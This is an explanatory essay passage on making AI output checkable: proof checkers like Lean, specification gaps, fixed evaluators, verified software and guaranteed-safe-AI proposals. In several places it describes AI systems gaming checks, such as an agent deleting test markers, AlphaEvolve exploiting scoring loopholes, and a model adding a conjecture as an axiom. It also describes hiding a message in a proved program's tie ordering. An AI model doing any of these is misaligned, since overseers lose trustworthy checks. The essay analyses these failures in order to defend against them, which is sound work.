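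The trilemma is plausible when people have to review every change. If a team can review eight changes a day and the system starts making 16, the team must slow the system down, ask for simpler changes or leave half the changes unreviewed. But a tool that halves the time per review would let the team review all 16 to the same standard, so speed would rise with no loss of novelty or safety. The trade-off therefore depends on the checking methods available and does not follow from open-endedness alone.

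### Keeping an unpredictable system within limits

A small change to the coin-tossing example shows that unpredictable products can still be confined. Suppose the marker moves at random in all four directions on an endless north-south road ten squares wide, and a fixed rule cancels any move that would leave the road. The marker's position along the road becomes harder to predict over time, and the system still satisfies both parts of the definition. Yet it is easy to prove from the rule that the marker will never leave the road.

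Novelty and learnability do not imply a general loss of control, though they do mean that people cannot rely on foreseeing each product unless they keep studying the system. AlphaGo's strategies, for example, surprised professionals while the rules of Go stayed the same. Wiener's claim that intelligence and subservience conflict may still be true of some machines, but unexpected behavior is not enough to support it.

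A limit of this kind works only if people can state it precisely. It is fairly easy to list the files an agent may open or to cut off its internet access, and Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits. It is much harder to write a rule that allows every useful scientific discovery but blocks every one that could help someone make a biological weapon. In such cases, people have to judge each result, which takes longer when the results are more novel. Making an agent more open-ended then strongly tends to make it harder to control. Better tools can weaken this tendency, and so can the budget Sheth and colleagues propose for how much may change from one product to the next.

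The limit and the evidence it relies on also have to stay outside the system's control. That is largely a design choice. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the rules of its search outside the agents' control but left the markers within their control, and OpenClaw's self-modifying add-ons give the agent access to the instructions meant to guide it. A Gödel machine could have access to its own check, because it would have to prove that a change to the check served its present goal. A system that accepts changes based on test results lacks this protection, so if it can weaken the test, a harmful change may pass as easily as a good one.

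## Programs and proofs written by trained systems

A test is easiest to keep out of a system's reach when the system only has to hand over finished work. A language model that nobody can verify may still write a program or mathematical proof that a small program written by people can check without any information about the model.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs.

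Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", the author writes a function that takes a pair (p, q) and returns (q, p). The kernel checks that the function returns the right kind of proof, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a date doesn't return a price. If the author writes (p, q) by mistake, the kernel rejects the function because the pair starts with a proof of P instead of a proof of Q.

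A short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Lean defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The statement 0 + n = n needs a proof because the first rule covers only a zero on the right. For n = 0, that rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the statement is true for some n, it is also true for the next number, because the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1, which equals n + 1 by assumption. Checking these two steps lets the kernel confirm the statement for every n, whereas tests can cover only finitely many values.

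Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it only requires following its steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that users have long relied on automatic tools to fill in steps, and that nobody has to trust those tools because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any invalid proof. A language model is another such tool. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, settled a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, and that they had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. In the AI-assisted hardware and software project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no person reviewed any of the proofs. People checked only whether each proof had passed and whether its statement was the intended one.

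### What people still have to trust

The kernel itself could be wrong, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so they can check a proof with more than one. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

A proof also depends on its axioms. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an item from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat different things as the same, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. An author can add others. A model asked to prove a famous conjecture could add the conjecture itself as an axiom and finish in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who reads the list can easily catch this.

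Some proofs rely on more than Lean's kernel. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, runs part of its check as compiled code to save time, so its users must also trust Lean's compiler.

These loopholes matter more when the author is a model trained to get its proofs accepted. A person making honest mistakes is unlikely to stumble on a proof that exploits an unknown bug, but a trained system might find one by trying many things, as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine found that it could delete the markers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, checks proofs with Comparator, a program meant to withstand deliberate cheating. The model works in one closed environment and Comparator checks the result in another. Comparator keeps its own copy of the conjecture and accepts a submission only if the statement, and every definition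 it depends on, is identical to that copy. It also rejects unpermitted axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary proof, which would have been too long for anyone to check. According to Hindustan Times, the non-profit that develops Lean said the next day that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody has read the whole proof or can say in detail how Claude found it, but the theorem does not depend on either.

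OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went through the same process. The model produced it on October 16, and the Lean check was complete a day later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology pointed out that people still had to compare the statement in Lean with the one in the paper. The Lean version in fact proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time, though one strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Brunner and colleagues soon built on the result, proving that the weaker assumption they suggest as a replacement for the hypothesis is equivalent to one that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990.

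noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a Lean proof. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other counts put the share closer to half. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

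A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch explains, in a summary on the page of *‘Give this paper a good review’*, that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The reports on the withdrawal do not mention whether any of the three had a Lean proof, but very probably none had one for its main result. Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that needed the wrong sign. If Lean had confirmed the theorem with a different argument, OpenAI could have substituted that argument and kept the paper.

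Reports also disagree about who found the error, which was discovered only after publication. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, argued in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. The same model wrote both groups of papers, and readers of the unformalised ones have to consider how reliable the model is or check the arguments themselves.

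### A correct theorem beside a different proof

A Lean proof vouches for the theorem it states and not for any explanation published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof based on the factorisation

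(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The chatbot used the correct one instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the faulty argument would have been misled, although the theorem is true.

They found the same kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down after a finite time. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean code uses five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has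 said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians also want to learn from the written proof, and the Lean certificate doesn't help them do that. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that OpenAI's paper go through the same peer review as any other.

### The specification gap

A checker can confirm only what its specification requires, which may be less than people wanted. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it meets this specification:

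Ordered: no number in the output is larger than the one after it.

A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The kernel would be right to accept the proof. The company could add that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. But then a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose one of the threes. The missing condition is:

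Same elements: every number appears exactly as often in the output as in the input.

With both conditions, any list of numbers has only one correct output, but the specification still doesn't limit how long a program can take. A program could satisfy it by trying one arrangement after another until it found an ordered one. Twenty different numbers have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years.

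When a program has been proved to meet its specification, what kind of system wrote it matters only for behavior the specification leaves open. For example, suppose a program must sort customer records by surname, but the specification leaves open which of two customers called Smith comes first. If there are ten pairs of customers who share a surname, the specification permits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outputs. A model with a hidden objective could write a program that uses the choice of order to send a ten-bit message, and the proof would still be valid. Requiring tied records to keep their original order would close this channel.

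This kind of gap is harmless in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the theorem does not state that the algorithm is useful. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* points out that both companies' papers say plainly that nobody is meant to run their algorithms.

Even experts can disagree about whether a statement is the right one. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity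 Stunt*, objects that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept as a solution unless the solver also establishes further properties. Running the kernel again cannot settle this objection, because it concerns what was proved rather than the logic of the proof.

Researchers can make such gaps less likely. The proofs would not reveal a mistake in *count-catcher*'s definitions, so its team also tested the checker on more than twelve million generated and altered certificates, and it accepted only those with a correct count. The Lean code in *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) defines a circuit both as a list of gates and as a graph, and proves that the two versions compute the same function. A mistake in one definition would probably have broken that proof. But someone still has to read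 the final statement. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), which reports research largely driven by language models, states that only human inspection can establish that the formal definitions match the intended ones.

### Searching for programs with a fixed evaluator

Some answers need no proof because a computer can check them directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in May 2025, searches for such answers. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, code that runs and scores each candidate program. Language models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The system evaluates each new version and keeps promising ones for later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar search to rewrite itself, but AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself.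 It changes the candidate program and cannot change the evaluator.

One of its results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can confirm the new method by multiplying out its formulas, regardless of what produced them.

AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google preferred the rule to a trained network partly because engineers can read, debug and predict it. The rule is a readable program, although the trained system that wrote it is not readable. This approach works when a short program can do the job, but it would not help with a task that requires the vast store of facts Byrnes described.

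The evidence is stronger for the multiplication method, which is correct for all inputs, than for the scheduling rule, whose score came from a sample of simulated past workloads. Evaluators can also have loopholes. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems later in 2025, they found that it readily exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as a generous allowance for rounding errors.

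*FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a computer can test. Most guarantees that people want from software also require such a proof. For example, a bank wants a program that never pays the same invoice twice, not just one that handled a million sample payments correctly.

### Software that comes with a proof

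In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues measured how often language models could write a program and prove that it met a given formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications, and the models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. On an older Dafny test, in which models only had to complete the proofs of existing programs, the best rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have since improved greatly and have written far longer Lean proofs, so these figures are too low for current models.

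A low success rate also matters less here than in most uses of AI, because the checker catches the failures. If each attempt succeeds 27% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts produce at least one verified program is about 96% (1 − 0.73¹⁰). In practice the attempts are not independent, since a model that fails on a specification once may fail on it every time. But failed attempts only waste computing time, whereas an audit that misses a hidden objective 58% of the time gives no sign of which results are wrong.

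The proofs for Signal's code are one recent example of verification by AI agents. Another is *Keel* (2026), which concerns the small programs that users can run inside the Linux kernel. Linux checks that each program is safe before running it, but this check also rejects some safe programs. Researchers have proposed that the supplier of a program attach a proof of its safety, which a small checker inside the kernel would verify. A fault in that checker could let a dangerous program into the kernel.

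Keel is such a checker. Its designers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write both the checker and Lean proofs that its logic is sound, that it doesn't leak memory, and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. Lean checks all of the proofs, so the designers don't have to trust the AI tools to get them right. The theorems about the C code also assume two axioms about how C works, and the code still needs a correct compiler and processor, as seL4's does.

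A larger system may need several kinds of check. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Lean verifies the step from the specification to a chip design. Other tools compare that design with the version in Verilog, the language that chip-making software reads, and with the resulting network of logic gates. Lean could not make these comparisons in August 2026 because no general tool could import Verilog into it. Anyone who relies on the finished chip has to trust those other tools as well as Lean's kernel.

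### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The verifier can check what a large network produces, or a simple safeguard around it, instead of the network itself. Direct verification is still practical only for much smaller networks.

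A water tank shows how the three parts fit together. A trained system controls a pump that can add up to 3 litres a minute. The world model is that the tank starts empty and only the pump adds water. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. A hand-written gate turns the pump off whenever the level is above 90. The pump can therefore add water only when the level is 90 litres or below, so the level never exceeds 93. This proof holds whatever the trained system does, so nobody has to look at its weights.

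The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Under the programme, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications for particular fields, then produce controllers with proofs attached. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a variant that relies on probability. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

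Critics reply that a proof guarantees real-world behaviour only to the extent that its world model is accurate. If a storm adds 12 litres to a tank already containing 93, the tank overflows, but the proof is still valid because its model did not include rain. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious dangers involve things nobody can model well enough, such as the effects of a new DNA sequence on the human body, which better provers would not reveal.

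Defenders have two main answers. The first is that a monitor can compare the model with events and hand control to a simple backup when they disagree. A rise of more than 3 litres in a minute would show that the model of the tank was wrong, though perhaps too late for the first storm. The second is that the system can consider several models at once. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and give an action a 0.1%, 0.2% and 50% chance of causing harm, respectively. The action looks safe under the most likely model, but the average risk is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the least likely one, so a cautious system would refuse. Considering several models protects people only if at least one of them includes the danger.

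Harm is also hard to specify. Physicists and their critics could not agree on whether a million lines of Lean stated the right version of a well-defined mathematical problem, and "do not harm anyone" is far less well defined. The usual reply is to specify something narrower, such as a rule that a DNA printer may make only sequences from an approved list. This rule is easy to state and check without defining harm, but it prevents the printer from making anything new, which many users would want to do. A looser rule would allow more research but would require some of the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

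The third objection is that an agent acting in the world doesn't produce a single object to check. A proof is finished when the kernel receives it, but an agent that runs a company's purchasing for a month takes thousands of actions, and their effects depend on how suppliers respond. Checking each action separately would not be enough, because a hundred purchases can each be within the limit and together exceed the budget.

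Some of this work can be put into a form that the company can check. The agent could write a purchasing program that the company verifies before use, or a gate could keep a running total of the month's spending and refuse any order that would exceed the budget. That total is easy to specify. There is no such test for whether the agent negotiated well or misled a supplier, so for those parts of the job the company would still depend on audits and monitoring of the trained system.
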